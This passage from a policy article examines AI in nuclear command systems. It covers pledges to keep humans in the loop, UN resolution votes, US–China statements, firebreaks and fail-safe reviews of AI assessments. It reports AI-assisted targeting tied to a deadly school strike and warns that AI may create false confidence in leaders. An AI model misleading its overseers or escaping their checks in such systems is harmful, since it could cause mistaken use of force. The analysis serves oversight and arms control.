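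The Trump administration kept the commitment. In its report to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty conference in May 2026, it promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions. France cited the 2022 joint paper in its report for the same conference.

Russia's wording leaves it the most room. A "decisive role" for people could still leave nearly everything else to machines, and the statement doesn't explain how it applies to Perimeter. In December 2024 Russia also objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. The objection is fair, though Russia has an interest in avoiding restrictions. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, also found little clarity about what governments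 mean by human control or by a human in the loop.

Governments can also drop political promises. In 2023 the State Department proposed a declaration on military AI that called for human control over actions critical to nuclear use, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported at the time. Kimball points out that the current version no longer contains this language.

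### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution calls for states to maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, according to a United Nations summary. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations.

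None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three votes against. The committee vote on 6 November had been 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

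Most of the nuclear states support the principle of human control, but their statements mostly concern the decision to use a weapon. The resolution covers the whole command system and asks them to publish how they control it, and they may have objected to that wider scope. India had abstained, but in October 2026 it repeated that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

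The American position on military AI in general has hardened. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a broader resolution in the same committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States was one of five countries that voted against another resolution, which the committee approved with 166 votes in favor.

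### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi was the first of its kind between the two countries. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the Chinese summary said that AI "must be kept under human control" but did not mention nuclear weapons in that phrase. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The two governments also agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, neither of which includes enforcement or verification.

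Such a channel could still be useful. If one country's software produced a false alarm and its aircraft took off in response, a quick explanation might keep the other side from reacting. The channel would have the same weakness as the hotline, since an attacker could send the same explanation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account of Xi's words, reporting that he urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

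Bessent's version adds nothing on verification, because checking an alarm, unlike a nuclear strike, would not be a major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

In a joint declaration in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

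### What human control needs besides a final approval

A President who approves a launch because a screen shows an attack has made a human decision only in the narrowest sense. If software has discarded evidence against an attack, the President's approval does not make the alarm more reliable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written in September 2026 by its senior director Isabelle Williams, questions what human control means when leaders rely on AI assessments. Leaders may have no choice but to rely on them if AI has also shortened the time available.

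Agahi gives an example from conventional war. In 2026 the United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in Iran. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She attributes this to relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Whatever part software played, an officer checking a missile alarm would have far less time to examine the evidence for an assessment.

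Arms Control Today published two articles on the problem in November 2026. *AI and Nuclear Command* argues that security agreements have to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations* concerns the wider use of AI in nuclear forces.

Kimball wants early-warning algorithms to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, so that a software error alone could not fire a missile. He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he suggests that governments hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use.

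A physical gap is a strong safeguard because engineers can inspect it without understanding the AI. But it protects only the last steps. A false assessment could still get past it if an officer read it out on a conference call and everyone believed it. Shanahan warned in 2025 that AI that combines many sources could create "false confidence" in the information reaching leaders. To guard against that, officers need direct access to the sensor data, without the AI in between, as SAC and the NMCC had in 1979.

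Williams recommends *fail-safe reviews*, which are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Past reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that human judgement remained central and that engineers could test a technology adequately. She thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also wants the reviews to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support, because these affect how leaders interpret a warning even though they lie outside the launch system.

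The Defense Innovation Unit's plan shows how hard such a review would be. In it, the unit asks for software that updates its models of weapons in real time, and says it would prefer companies that can retrain and redeploy their AI continually. A reviewer might approve a system in January that treated signals differently by June. For anything that feeds a nuclear alarm, freezing the software between reviews and repeating the tests after every change would be safer, but a frozen system may not recognise a new missile.

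A useful review would also follow individual alarms through the whole system, with questions such as:

- Which signals did the software discard, and did anyone look at a sample of them?
- Could the officer reach the original sensor data, and how long did it take?
- How often did officers disagree with the software, and who turned out to be right?
- What happened when the software failed or gave no answer?

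The third question matters because officers who never disagree with the software may have excellent software or may have stopped checking it. Reviewers can tell which only by giving the officers some alarms that the software gets wrong. Governments could do all of this without revealing their methods to one another, but other countries would then have to trust the results. Kimball's proposal that nuclear states regularly report to a group of experts would only partly solve this problem, because the group could compare procedures but would find it very hard to confirm that a command post was using the software its government had described.
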